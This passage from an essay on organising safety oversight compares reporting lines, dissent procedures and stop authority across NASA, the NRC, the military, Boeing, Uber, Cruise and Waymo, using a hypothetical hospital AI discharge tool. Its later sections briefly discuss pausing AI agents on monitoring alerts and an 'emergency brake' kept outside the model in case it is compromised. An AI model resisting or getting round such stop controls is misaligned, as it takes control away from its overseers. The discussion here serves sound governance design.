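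In the invented hospital, the safety officer would report to the safety chief of the whole hospital group, who would report to the group's chief executive. She would still work on the wards every day. If the head of medicine launched the discharge tool with 3% of its letters faulty, she could tell the safety chief that afternoon, and he could raise it with the person who appoints heads of medicine.

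BP later adopted something similar. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from the contractor Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. BP then set up a central safety division whose head reported to the chief executive. The division had its own experts inside the operating businesses and the power to intervene in their work. This is good evidence that BP found the argument persuasive, but it does little to show that the change made BP safer, because the company changed a great deal else in the same period and regulators and courts were watching it closely.

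A single disaster also cannot show how often the same structure does no harm. Many refineries have specialists who report to the site manager, and most of those refineries have never had an explosion. Hopkins's argument is more convincing as an account of how warnings get lost than as an estimate of how many accidents a new reporting line would prevent.

A specialist's influence probably depends on the support of senior leaders, the company's procedures and the specialist's personal credibility, as well as on the reporting line.

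Each of these could make up for a weak reporting line or undermine a strong one. If the hospital's written procedure makes every launch wait for a safety review, the officer gets a hearing even if she reports to the head of medicine. But doctors may ignore an officer who reports to the chief executive if they think she doesn't understand how a ward works. Credibility also depends partly on the structure, because an officer whose advice leaders keep overruling will probably lose the respect of those leaders' staff. The three factors are therefore not fully separate from the reporting line.

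Safety managers in other industries describe similarly mixed experiences. In the trade magazine article *Position of Influence*, Johnson interviewed a director at the energy company Xcel who thought that reporting to the chief executive gave safety "automatic credibility". Another safety manager formally reported to human resources but in practice dealt with the president or the head of operations, and thought the reporting line mattered little in a company that valued safety. A third, who also reported to human resources, complained that his manager could not help with technical questions. These accounts could all be right, since they come from different companies and the second manager already had the access that a better reporting line is supposed to provide.

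Formal position may matter most after an argument has failed. In *How do safety professionals' influence managers within organizations*, Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues (2021) asked safety professionals about specific times they had tried to change a manager's mind, and identified ten tactics. People mostly began with facts and reasons, but when they had to try again, they turned more to finding allies and showing that rules or authority supported the request. An officer with a strong case and a reasonable manager may never need her reporting line, but she probably will if she has to make a second or third attempt.

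A good reporting line also does not guarantee that anyone does the safety work. In *Guidance on Organisational Structures*, Clark, Gray and Sorensen (2009) surveyed European airlines for an aviation safety working group and received nine replies. Seven airlines had a safety department that reported directly to the accountable manager, the executive who answers for the airline's safety. Only two of them mentioned regular formal meetings between the department and that manager. Three said they had a programme for managing risk, but Clark and colleagues judged that none of the nine had a fully working one. Nine replies are too few to represent the industry, but they show that an airline can have the recommended structure without a fully working risk programme. Clark and colleagues still recommended an independent safety department that acts with the chief executive's full authority.

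### Boeing's engineers who work for the regulator

Some assurance engineers at Boeing effectively answer to both the company and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets selected Boeing employees approve some designs and tests on its behalf. These engineers can refuse an approval, which gives them real power over the programme, but Boeing pays their salaries.

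Until 2009 the FAA appointed such engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its technical staff. The FAA then let Boeing run the work through its own unit, which chose and supervised the engineers. Their task stayed much the same, but their link to the regulator became less direct. This looks like a natural test of the reporting line, though an imperfect one, because Boeing's commercial pressures also changed in those years as it hurried to bring out the 737 MAX.

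In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the engineers. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. The House of Representatives' transport committee published these figures in 2020 in its report on the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The figures show that many people who held a formal veto did not feel free to use it, as Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority would suggest. No matching survey exists from before 2009, so nobody can tell how much of the pressure came with the new arrangement.

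After the crashes, Boeing reorganised the management of the unit to separate the engineers from the managers whose aircraft they were checking. Congress had also ordered an independent expert panel to review the company's safety culture. The panel studied more than 4,000 pages of documents and seven surveys, held over 250 interviews, and published its report in February 2024.

The panel thought the new reporting lines were better because they had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere with the engineers or retaliate against them, and had made it clearer to everyone that the engineers were supposed to be independent. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who loses work first in a downturn.

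This is probably the closest thing to a direct judgement on what happens when a company moves the reporting lines of people who do assurance work. It supports moving them, and also shows how a company can do so incompletely. If a programme manager can still influence an engineer's pay or ranking, the old reporting line still affects what matters most to the engineer. The hospital would have the same problem if its safety officer formally reported to the chief executive but the head of medicine still filled in half of her appraisal.

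The panel judged whether managers *could* retaliate, not whether Boeing's aircraft became safer. Accidents would not have settled whether the new reporting lines worked either. A month before the panel reported, the cover over an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not refitted its bolts. Engineers who approve designs would not normally check those bolts, so the accident is little evidence either way.

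### People who work on responsible AI

Research on AI staff is mostly about how they experience their jobs. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. The interviewees found it hard to get attention for ethics when product launches came first, and hard to show results to companies that rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they depended on. People who raised concerns often took some personal risk.

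The earlier *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations and described similar obstacles, including unclear accountability and incentives that did not reward the work. The practitioners' situation resembles that in Dalton's factories, where specialists also depended on managers with other priorities. Reorganisations add a difficulty that a better reporting line might not solve, because a safety officer who reports to the right vice-president may have to start again a few months later with one who doesn't know her.

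Both studies chose people who were already trying to change their companies and who may notice resistance more than others do. Neither study compared the systems produced by companies with strong posts with those produced by companies with weak ones. The studies support the claim that authority matters to people who do this work, but they don't show how much difference it makes to users.

More recent work has counted posts rather than examined what they achieve. Schmitt's *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (2024, since updated) found 258 organisations worldwide with a chief-level AI executive by August 2026, up from fewer than ten before 2020. About half had created a new post, and the rest had added AI to an existing one, such as chief data officer. Schmitt expects the second approach to struggle as AI spreads, though his count does not test this. He argues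 that the executive's attention is divided, the old job needs different skills, and people are unsure who answers for an AI system's decisions.

These executives are also not quite safety officers. *The rise of AI accountability* (2026), by the British standards body BSI, says their usual purpose is to direct strategy and speed up the adoption of AI. BSI looked at four arrangements: a chief AI officer, a wider job for an existing executive, a council or similar shared body, and ownership by each business unit. It found little evidence that any of them consistently did better than the others or was best at preventing failures. BSI sells training in AI management, so it had little to gain from this finding.

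Its summary of other surveys suggests that attention to AI at the top of a company often produces no matching change further down. In data on 3,000 companies, 40% had a board or board committee that oversaw AI, but only 12% had policies on human oversight of AI systems. At least 70% of the companies with board oversight therefore had no such policy. A safety officer who reported directly to the board of one of these companies could tell it that the discharge tool had no human check, and learn that nobody had ever required one.

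In another survey that BSI cites, Foundry's *AI Priorities Study* (2026), 28% of organisations over ten years old had a programme for governing AI, compared with 11% of those under five years old. Large companies were about twice as likely to have one as small and medium-sized ones. If organisations with such programmes had fewer AI failures, the reason might be their age, money and experience rather than the programmes.

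Counts of reported failures can mislead, because changing the reporting line can also change how many failures staff report. Suppose the hospital's discharge tool produces six faulty letters a week, and staff report only two because they fear annoying the head of medicine. The hospital then moves the safety officer out of his department. The number of faulty letters falls to four a week, but staff now trust her and report all four. Reported failures have doubled, even though actual failures have fallen by a third.

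Checking a random sample of letters would avoid this, and it is easier to do with AI than with refineries or space shuttles because AI produces many outputs to check. To distinguish reliably between 3% and 2% faulty letters, a researcher would need to check about 3,800 letters under each arrangement. One hospital producing 200 letters a week would reach that number in 19 weeks. Comparing only two hospitals would not be a fair test, since they might differ in many other ways, but a group of twenty could draw lots to decide which ten moved their safety officer's reporting line first. None of the studies of responsible-AI staff described here ran a test like this.

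## How is a disagreement settled, and does the AI run meanwhile?

Even a safety officer with an ideal reporting line will sometimes disagree with the operational head, and someone will have to decide between them. Because that takes time, the organisation also needs a default rule for whether the AI runs in the meantime. This rule can affect more patients than the final decision does.

### What a five-day dispute costs

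Suppose the discharge tool now serves all ten hospitals in a group and writes 400 summaries a day, of which 3% are faulty. The safety officer wants it off, the head of medicine wants it on, and they need five working days to get a decision. If the tool runs meanwhile, the group sends out 2,000 summaries, of which 60 are faulty, 40 more than the 1% standard allows. If they pause the tool, doctors write all 2,000 by hand. At ten minutes each, with a good template, that takes about 333 hours, or nearly a full week's work for eight doctors.

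Doctors make mistakes too. The group could also keep the tool on but have a doctor read every draft. The table assumes that reading a draft takes two minutes and catches two out of three faulty summaries.

| During the five days | Faulty letters sent | Doctors' extra time |
|---|---|---|
| The tool runs as before | 60 | None |
| The tool runs and doctors read every draft | 20 | 67 hours |
| Doctors write by hand and get 1% wrong | 20 | 333 hours |
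| Doctors write by hand and get 5% wrong | 100 | 333 hours |

If doctors are very accurate, pausing the tool prevents 40 faulty letters but takes about eight hours of a doctor's time for each one prevented. If they get 5% wrong, pausing it makes things worse for patients. Having doctors check every draft looks like the best choice here, but only while they read carefully, and people tend to skim after a few hundred good drafts.

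The default also affects how the two sides behave. The head of medicine loses nothing by asking for another study if the tool stays on, while the safety officer can wait without losing anything if it stays off. A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence. For example, the group could let the tool run for five days and then require a pause unless the chief executive has decided otherwise.

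### Matching the risk to a rank

The US military avoids some of these arguments by deciding in advance who may sign for each level of risk. Its system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers both hardware and software, and the current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A safety specialist grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. Slides from NDIA, an American defence industry association, show the grid:

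| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An official senior enough for the level of risk must then accept it. Under a Pentagon instruction quoted in NDIA slides (2015), the programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who is more senior, and High risks go to the acquisition executive, who heads buying for a whole military service. A representative of the people who will use the equipment must also agree to Serious and High risks. The official can still refuse a risk that the users have agreed to, according to an earlier NDIA presentation.

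AcqNotes' *Element 7 "Accept risk and document"* quotes the standard's requirement that officials accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, so the equipment is kept away from people until a dispute is settled. This rule dates only from March 2007. Before then, officials accepted the risk that remained after engineers had tried every fix, which left more room to expose people before the risk was accepted.

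The specialist can't veto anything under this arrangement, but her risk rating determines who has to decide. Suppose the hospital group copied it, with the head of medicine signing for Serious risks and the chief executive for High ones. A summary that omits a blood thinner could lead to a death, so the hazard is catastrophic. If the safety officer rates a death as "occasional", the risk is High and the chief executive must decide. If she rates it as "remote", the risk is Serious and the head of medicine signs for his own tool.

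That gives everyone a reason to argue about the grade, particularly for AI, where there may be no accident history from which to judge what "remote" means. Air Force (2023) rules for one of its centres address part of this problem by sending doubts about who may accept a risk to policy officials outside the programme. They also have the centre's safety office keep a database of accepted High and Serious risks that safety staff at headquarters can check. By 2024 a Defense Department working group was listing gaps in MIL-STD-882E for a future update, according to an NDIA presentation.

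A senior signature has limits as well, because an acquisition executive relies on papers that the programme's own staff wrote.

### Taking the dispute to a common superior

Under concurrence, the safety officer and the head of medicine take their dispute to the chief executive, who may not be an expert on medicine or AI. The case therefore has to be easy to understand and quick to decide. NASA's procedure for formal dissent shows one way to prepare it.

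The governance handbook of NASA (2020) gives employees three choices when they face a decision. They can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. A dissent then goes through these steps:

1. The dissenter asks for the objection to be recorded and resolved.
2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, along with their positions, reasons and recommendations.
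3. They present the case together to the next level of management.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal one level at a time, up to NASA's administrator.

A manager who overrules a lower-level decision must explain why to the person who raised the issue and to the managers above.

The joint statement is probably the most useful part for a hospital. The safety officer and the head of medicine would agree that 3% of the tool's summaries are faulty, then notice that neither knows what share of handwritten ones are faulty. Somebody could check a few hundred old letters in two or three days, and the answer might end the dispute before it reached the chief executive.

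Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, describe the formal dissent procedure at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The independent technical authority first tries to mediate. If that fails, it guides the dissenter through the process and makes sure the necessary data are available. They also describe "churn", which most often arises when a programme has accepted a risk and people keep disagreeing without ever filing a dissent. Sometimes the mere threat of a dissent delays a decision. A formal procedure can therefore save time by forcing a dispute to end.

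Escalating an objection can also be slow. Goddard's engineering chain has eight levels, from a project's lead systems engineer to the administrator, so an objection that spent a week at each step would take seven weeks to reach the administrator. By comparison, Columbia's last flight lasted 16 days. The head of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing, but the steps listed in the handbook do not include pausing the work.

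### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has one procedure for objections to drafts and another for objections to settled positions.

Under a March 2014 directive (NRC 2014), employees who object to a draft can file a "non-concurrence". The objection goes with the draft to the official who will sign it. Managers must adjust the schedule to allow time for a response, and may not blame the objector for the delay. The official can still sign the draft, so despite the procedure's name, employees have a right to be heard but no power to block it.

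Once the NRC has settled its position, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion". Under the current directive (NRC, 2023), a panel, normally of three members, studies the objection. One member usually comes from a list that the objector can supply. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and is not bound by the panel's report. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners. Objectors must carry out their assigned tasks under the final decision even if they still disagree.

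The NRC aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77. If the hospital group took 135 business days to decide and left the tool on, it would send 54,000 summaries, with 1,080 more faulty ones than the standard allows. The NRC tells managers to act sooner when an objection appears to involve an immediate danger to the public, and some cases take less time.

A dispute about the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows what can happen while a disagreement is unresolved. On December 15, 2016, one of the two emergency diesel generators for the plant's third reactor failed during a test. These generators power safety equipment if the reactor loses its outside supply. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator out of service. The NRC says it extended this limit to 21 days and then to 62.

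Troy Pruett, who oversaw the agency's inspectors at plants in that region, filed formal objections to both extensions. *Palo Verde Nuclear Plant Still Ran After Backup Equipment Exploded* (Randazzo, 2017) reported that the reactor ran for 57 days during the repairs. The panel delivered its report on June 5, 2017, and the decision against Pruett followed on June 28. This was more than four months after the 57 days ended, so even a decision in his favor would have come too late to stop the reactor from running with one generator.

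Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, argues that the panel's own findings supported Pruett. The panel noted that, under agency guidance, staff should not consider requests for more than 14 days, and that the plant's risk calculation assumed all other safety equipment would be available. It also found no real difference between this request and one from another plant that the agency had refused in 2015. A majority of the panel still thought the extensions were justified. Lochbaum worked for a group that often criticised the NRC. Also, a panel can fault how an agency reached a decision and still think the decision was right.

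Palo Verde's licence had a sensible default, which let the reactor run for ten days and then required it to shut down. But the agency extended that limit more than once before the objections could be heard. A time limit therefore protects people only if it is harder to extend it than to let it expire and accept the consequences.

Few people use the procedure. In November 2014 the NRC (2014) reported 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, two or three a year. It had decided 24, and one objector had withdrawn. In an agency survey, 15% of employees said they would be unwilling to use the procedure. These figures do not show how often an objection changed a decision. *Stifling Dissent*, by the American watchdog group POGO, looked at such channels across the US government and found few public cases in which dissent had led to change.

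*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two procedures for differing views, and the agency's tracking data confirmed complaints that they were slow. Harrison also warned that the number of objections is a poor measure of success, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. The 2023 directive added a quick attempt at settlement, with a goal of ten business days. Some people think handling dissent still takes too much effort, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that the NRC hear differing views without spending disproportionate resources on them.

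### Who should have to prove the case?

The burden of proof in a NASA disagreement depends largely on whether somebody wrote a requirement beforehand. A programme that wants to depart from a written requirement has to ask for permission, so it has to make the case itself. NASA also expects a dissenter to bring a well-supported argument and will not consider "vague or unyielding opposition". Where no requirement covers the issue, this could repeat the mistake of the Columbia flight, when engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger.

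The same division would work reasonably well at the hospital. The 1% limit is written down, so the head of medicine should have to justify running the tool at 3%. No standard covers tone, so if the safety officer thinks patients misunderstand the tool's cheerful tone, she should have to produce some evidence. But operational heads would then have a reason to keep the list of requirements short.

The reliability of a test also depends on the sample size. Suppose the group agrees that the safety officer can pause the tool if she finds at least three faulty summaries in a random sample of 100. A tool that exactly meets the 1% standard would fail this test about 8% of the time, and a tool with a 3% error rate would pass it about 42% of the time. If the threshold were instead ten faulty summaries in a sample of 500, the acceptable tool would fail about 3% of the time and the tool with the 3% error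 rate would pass about 7% of the time, but reading 500 summaries at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. After a failed test, the head of medicine would have to show why the tool should be turned back on.

This works because faulty letters are fairly easy to count and can often be corrected. If a mistake could kill many people at once, it would be absurd to wait for ten examples, and the people who want to proceed should carry the burden of proof from the start. There is a good case for putting that burden on the person who wants to stop when pausing is itself dangerous, as it might be for software that warns soldiers of incoming missiles.

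### Approvals that go out of date

AI makes these procedures harder because the system may change before anyone settles the dispute. If a supplier updates its model every month, a decision that takes 135 working days will concern a version that is about six updates old.

According to NDIA, when a US military official accepts a risk from equipment, that acceptance is valid only for a particular configuration, way of operating and environment. If accident reports or users' feedback later show that the risk is different, an official has to accept it again. Under the same rule, the discharge tool would lose its approval if its underlying model were replaced or if the tool were moved from general medicine to a children's ward.

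Taken literally, that rule would keep the tool off for nearly a quarter of all working days, given monthly updates and a five-day review of each. The group can avoid this by keeping the old version running while the safety officer tests the new one. Repeating the 500-summary test every month would cause roughly one false alarm every three years, which seems tolerable.

But the group can only do this if the supplier cooperates. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of every change and to keep the old version available long enough to test the new one. If the supplier refuses, or changes something it considers too minor to mention, the safety officer could run the same 50 old cases through the tool each morning and look for unexpected differences. If the supplier withdraws the approved version, the group must choose between an untested model and no model. ITPro's *Preparing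 for an AI 'kill switch'* reports advice to have a fallback plan for important work and to avoid depending on one provider. Following that advice would also put the group in a better position to refuse an update.

### Systems that act faster than an appeal

The discharge tool only drafts letters, but an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself, might also send them and order the patient's drugs. An agent handling 400 patients over an eight-hour day would deal with 50 an hour. Even if the chief executive heard an appeal the same afternoon, the agent could have dealt with 200 patients by then, so somebody needs the authority to stop it before the appeal is heard.

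OpenAI has a rule of this kind for its most severe monitoring alerts. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, the rule calls for pausing the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. At the hospital group, the agent would handle about 25 patients in those 30 minutes.

Stopping the agent may not stop everything it has started. Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction that another system has already received. The hospital's staff would similarly have to find the drug orders that had reached the pharmacy. Many organisations may struggle even to stop the agent. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals cited by ITPro, 79% had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time, although the survey came from Kiteworks, a data security software company.

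On October 10, 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed an "emergency brake" for advanced AI. In a post quoted in NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*, he wrote that an authorised person should always be able to pause a model or shut it down mid-task. He wanted companies to assume that a model is compromised and contain it from the start. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that the controls should sit outside the model, so that stopping it does not depend on its cooperation. The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* notes that the post was a personal view and set no timeline or technical standard.

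The choice of authorised person matters a great deal. The supplier is a poor choice, since it cannot see what happens on the wards, and Nadella himself wants to separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The head of medicine understands what a pause would do to patients, but he is also the most likely to need the agent that day. The safety officer is more independent, but if she works 40 hours a week, she is absent for 128 of the 168 hours in which the agent might go wrong.

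It is probably best to authorise several people to pause the agent, and to limit each person's power according to how much disruption a mistaken pause would cause. If the ten hospitals have 100 wards between them, pausing the agent on one ward means writing about four letters a day by hand, which takes 40 minutes. Any nurse or doctor on duty could reasonably have that power. Pausing it everywhere means 400 letters and 67 hours of work a day, so that decision should belong to the safety officer or a trained deputy on call. The group should also name these people in advance, or staff could lose hours finding out whose job it is. Britain's military rules on halting AI do not specify who has this authority.

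People also need to know that a false alarm will not count against them, because a nurse who has to justify every unnecessary pause to the head of medicine will soon stop pausing the AI.

Restarting the agent can be slower than stopping it, because a stopped agent does no further harm and staff need time to trace unfinished orders and find out what went wrong. The group could require both the safety officer and the head of medicine to agree to a restart, with a deadline for the chief executive to decide if they cannot. Doctors will be writing letters by hand in the meantime, so they will press for a decision.

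## Should safety belong to the commander, the project team or an independent office?

Rules for settling disputes don't determine who should look after safety when there is no dispute. Some people would make the operational head personally answerable for it, others would put specialists in the team that builds the system, and others would set up an office independent of both. Organisations have tried all three, in military aviation, driverless cars, social media and government.

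### The commander answers for it

A commander controls most of what makes an operation safe or dangerous. He decides how long crews work, which repairs can wait and whether today's flight is necessary. If safety is someone else's job, he can leave it to them when he makes these decisions.

Britain built its rules for military flying around this argument after a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, crashed in Afghanistan on September 2, 2006. The crash killed 14 service personnel, according to Airforce Technology. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss for the government and published his report in October 2009. That December, in a statement titled *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. They included a new system of duty holders and an independent airworthiness authority under a senior officer.

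A duty holder is personally accountable for the safe operation of military aircraft. There are three levels of duty holder, and the head of the Royal Navy, Army or Royal Air Force is at the highest. A commander who cannot afford a repair can therefore take the problem to a more senior duty holder with a larger budget, but cannot transfer accountability for it to a safety adviser.

The independent authority, now called the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), opened on April 1, 2010. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, Haddon-Cave recommended a single regulator for all three services. It would report directly to the second permanent under-secretary, the official who now approves the most serious ethical risks of military AI. Toy (2014), then the MAA's head of regulation and certification, lists four recommendations that the government rejected, including one that the MAA itself release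 aircraft for service. The MAA sets rules and checks whether people follow them, but it does not make the release decision.

The regulator matters because personal accountability is a weak incentive when accidents are rare. Suppose a commander holds his post for two years, and his unit has a 1% chance of a fatal accident each year if he is careful and a 2% chance if he is careless. About 98% of careful commanders will leave without a fatal accident, and so will 96% of careless ones. Accident records alone would hardly distinguish the two groups, so somebody has to inspect the maintenance records as well.

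The incentive should work better for the hospital's discharge tool, because faulty letters are common enough that the hospital can count them while the head of medicine is still in his post.

Military speakers looking back on ten years of the British system credited both the duty holders and the regulator. The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) reports that the 2014 panel found the MAA effective and was satisfied that the Nimrod recommendations were in place as intended. The 2017 panel had nine members, some from civilian regulators, but the MAA's director had asked for the audit. These judgments are about whether the system works as designed, and it is harder to tell how many accidents it has prevented.

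### Uber gave safety to its head of operations

Driverless cars are a harsher test of making the person who runs an operation responsible for its safety. On March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Uber's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The test driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down.

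Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people, but the NTSB found that it had no safety division, no safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations did the safety manager's job on top of his own, although he had no experience of safety management.

Two earlier decisions had left the test driver as almost the only safeguard. In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two people in each car to one. It had introduced a tablet that made the second person's note-taking easier, and called the change an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Its 254 test drivers in Tempe could now form 254 crews instead of 127. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking switched on. The car avoided the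 woman in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Each decision had a sensible reason, but a head of operations who wants more cars on the road is badly placed to ask what other purpose the second person served. Uber also had a warning that drivers were breaking its ban on phones. Its supervisors seldom looked at the videos from inside the cars, yet they caught 18 drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so there were probably more.

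The NTSB named the distracted driver as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department as contributing factors. It did not single out the head of operations. Arizona's weak oversight makes Tempe an unfair test of the British system, which has a regulator as well as duty holders. Arizona did not require an application to test a self-driving car with somebody inside.

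After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, limited its tests to 25 miles an hour and installed cameras that alerted supervisors when a driver looked away. It also created a separate safety department under an experienced outsider. Uber moved the operational safety and training teams there from the operations department, which made them independent of the people who developed and tested the cars. Any employee could now ask Uber to suspend testing, but this right was weaker than stop authority because someone else could refuse the request.

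The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, and Uber expected to need until 2024 to finish them. The company also promised to publish more about safety (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit a few months later, so the new department never had a long trial.

### Nobody was in charge at Cruise

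On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet.

California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. The lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents.

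They found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met its regulators the next morning. The staff who attended planned to show a video instead of describing what happened. A poor internet connection disrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody told the regulators what they had missed. Some of the senior people at the meetings did not know about the dragging. Cruise had also given a paralegal the main responsibility for its written accident reports to the federal regulator, and the first two reports omitted the dragging.

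More than 200 people at Cruise had joined an online "war room", and the chief executive and chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team within a day. The lawyers concluded that "there was no captain of the ship". This supports the case for naming one person who must answer for safety, because each member of a large group can assume that somebody else has made the decision. But Cruise did have a chief executive, so naming one person helps only if that person takes charge.

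Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told outsiders and left the review of Cruise's safety processes to engineers, so its findings do not show how Cruise decided its cars were ready. The firm also worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators, though it was quite critical of its clients.

Cruise accepted the conclusions and created the post of chief safety officer. Nine people left that December, including leaders from its safety, legal and government affairs teams, and the chief executive had already left. In February 2024 Cruise gave the new post to Steve Kenner, who had worked on safety at Ford and several driverless-vehicle companies. He reported to the president in charge of administration rather than the president who ran technology, so the engineers' boss did not control his job. He was also to work directly with the board.

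Quinn Emanuel had also recommended that every accident report require the concurrence of a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer. Fortune (2024) described GM moving from a limited role to close involvement in Cruise's daily work. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, ten months after Kenner's appointment.

### Waymo's board of three

Waymo gives both its business leaders and its safety chief a part in the decision. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described a Safety Board of executives from safety, engineering and product. By February 2026 the board consisted of Peña, the chief safety officer, along with the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives, according to Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a Senate committee.

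Suppose Waymo wants to release new software that lets its cars drive in denser fog. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the steps:

1. Waymo sets safety targets before the evaluation begins, and the Safety Board approves them.
2. Twelve specialists, each responsible for one method of assessment, report on the software. One compares its predicted crash rate with that of human drivers, for example, and another looks at cybersecurity.
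3. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the twelve reports and recommends a decision.
4. The Safety Board decides whether to release the software, and also how many miles the cars may drive with it and in which cities.

Setting the targets first makes it harder to lower them for a release that people are impatient to see. The fourth step gives the board options besides yes and no, such as allowing the fog software in one city for a limited number of miles and waiting for the results. Favarò and colleagues write that a single event has blocked a whole deployment in the past.

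Peña's testimony leaves out how the three members settle a disagreement, which would matter most when Waymo badly wanted to launch. If two votes are enough, the product chief and the chief executive can outvote him, but if all three must agree, he has concurrence.

Waymo keeps assurance apart from these decisions. A team led by certified safety experts writes the safety case, the documented argument that the cars are safe enough. Its members did not develop or run the twelve methods, so the specialists who did check that the team has described them correctly. Another internal reviewer looks for bias. In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD, which it had hired, had audited its safety case programme and the staff who help its cars remotely. *Safe to Deploy* (Waymo, 2025) describes its account of the twelve criteria as the first that any driverless-car company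 had published in such detail, so few rivals could have learned much from the process before.

Peña told the senators that Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. By the company's comparison, they had about a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury as human drivers would have had over the same distance. Better sensors and more years of practice could explain this record as well as the Safety Board does. The board has not caught every problem, either. In January 2026 the NTSB was investigating illegal behaviour by Waymo's cars around school buses.

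### Specialists in the product team

People who want specialists in the product team worry more about when the specialist first hears of a decision than about who signs it. Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's team on the ethics, transparency and accountability of machine learning. She says in a February 2026 interview with Hindustan Times, *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*, that her team was an engineering unit within the core product.

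Many companies instead make responsible AI a pure policy or research group, which Chowdhury calls "personally my least favourite place for it to sit". She associates this with companies that care about appearances. The specialists are outward-facing and need an invitation to the meetings where people decide what to build, whereas her engineers were in those meetings by design.

At the hospital, a specialist who sits with the people configuring the discharge tool might hear that they plan to shorten the list of drugs in each letter, and she can object before anyone has done the work. A reviewer who first sees the finished tool three months later has to ask for a redesign, and the launch date will make that harder to get.

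Leveson advised keeping safety staff close to engineers and independent of project managers. A product team usually has one manager for both the engineering and the schedule, so a safety specialist who joins the team works closely with the engineers but isn't independent of the person responsible for the schedule. She may also come to share the team's view of its own work, which is why Waymo has people outside the team write the safety case.

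Chowdhury's team showed that insiders can publish awkward findings when it reported that Twitter's software was showing people more right-wing political material. Her working explanation was that the software reinforced what users already engaged with, as its designers had intended. The engineers could measure the effect, but they had no technical way to decide whether it was acceptable. "Who decides what is fair?" she asked. "Does Jack Dorsey decide?" Dorsey was then Twitter's chief executive. A specialist in the product team still needs somebody with authority to set the standard.

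Twitter dissolved the team after Elon Musk bought the company. Being part of engineering did not protect the team, although a new owner could have closed a policy department just as easily. Chowdhury later led responsible AI work at the US Defense Department and served as a science envoy, then stepped down as the Trump administration reorganised the office. She now thinks such teams will last only if the law requires them.

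Uber did the opposite of what Chowdhury advises by moving safety staff away from the people who developed and tested the cars. Neither example settles the matter, because Chowdhury's account is one person's view of a team she ran, and Uber's new department had little time to show results. The problems also differed, since Chowdhury feared that specialists would arrive too late to change the product, while Uber had nobody outside the testing operation checking it.

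### An independent office

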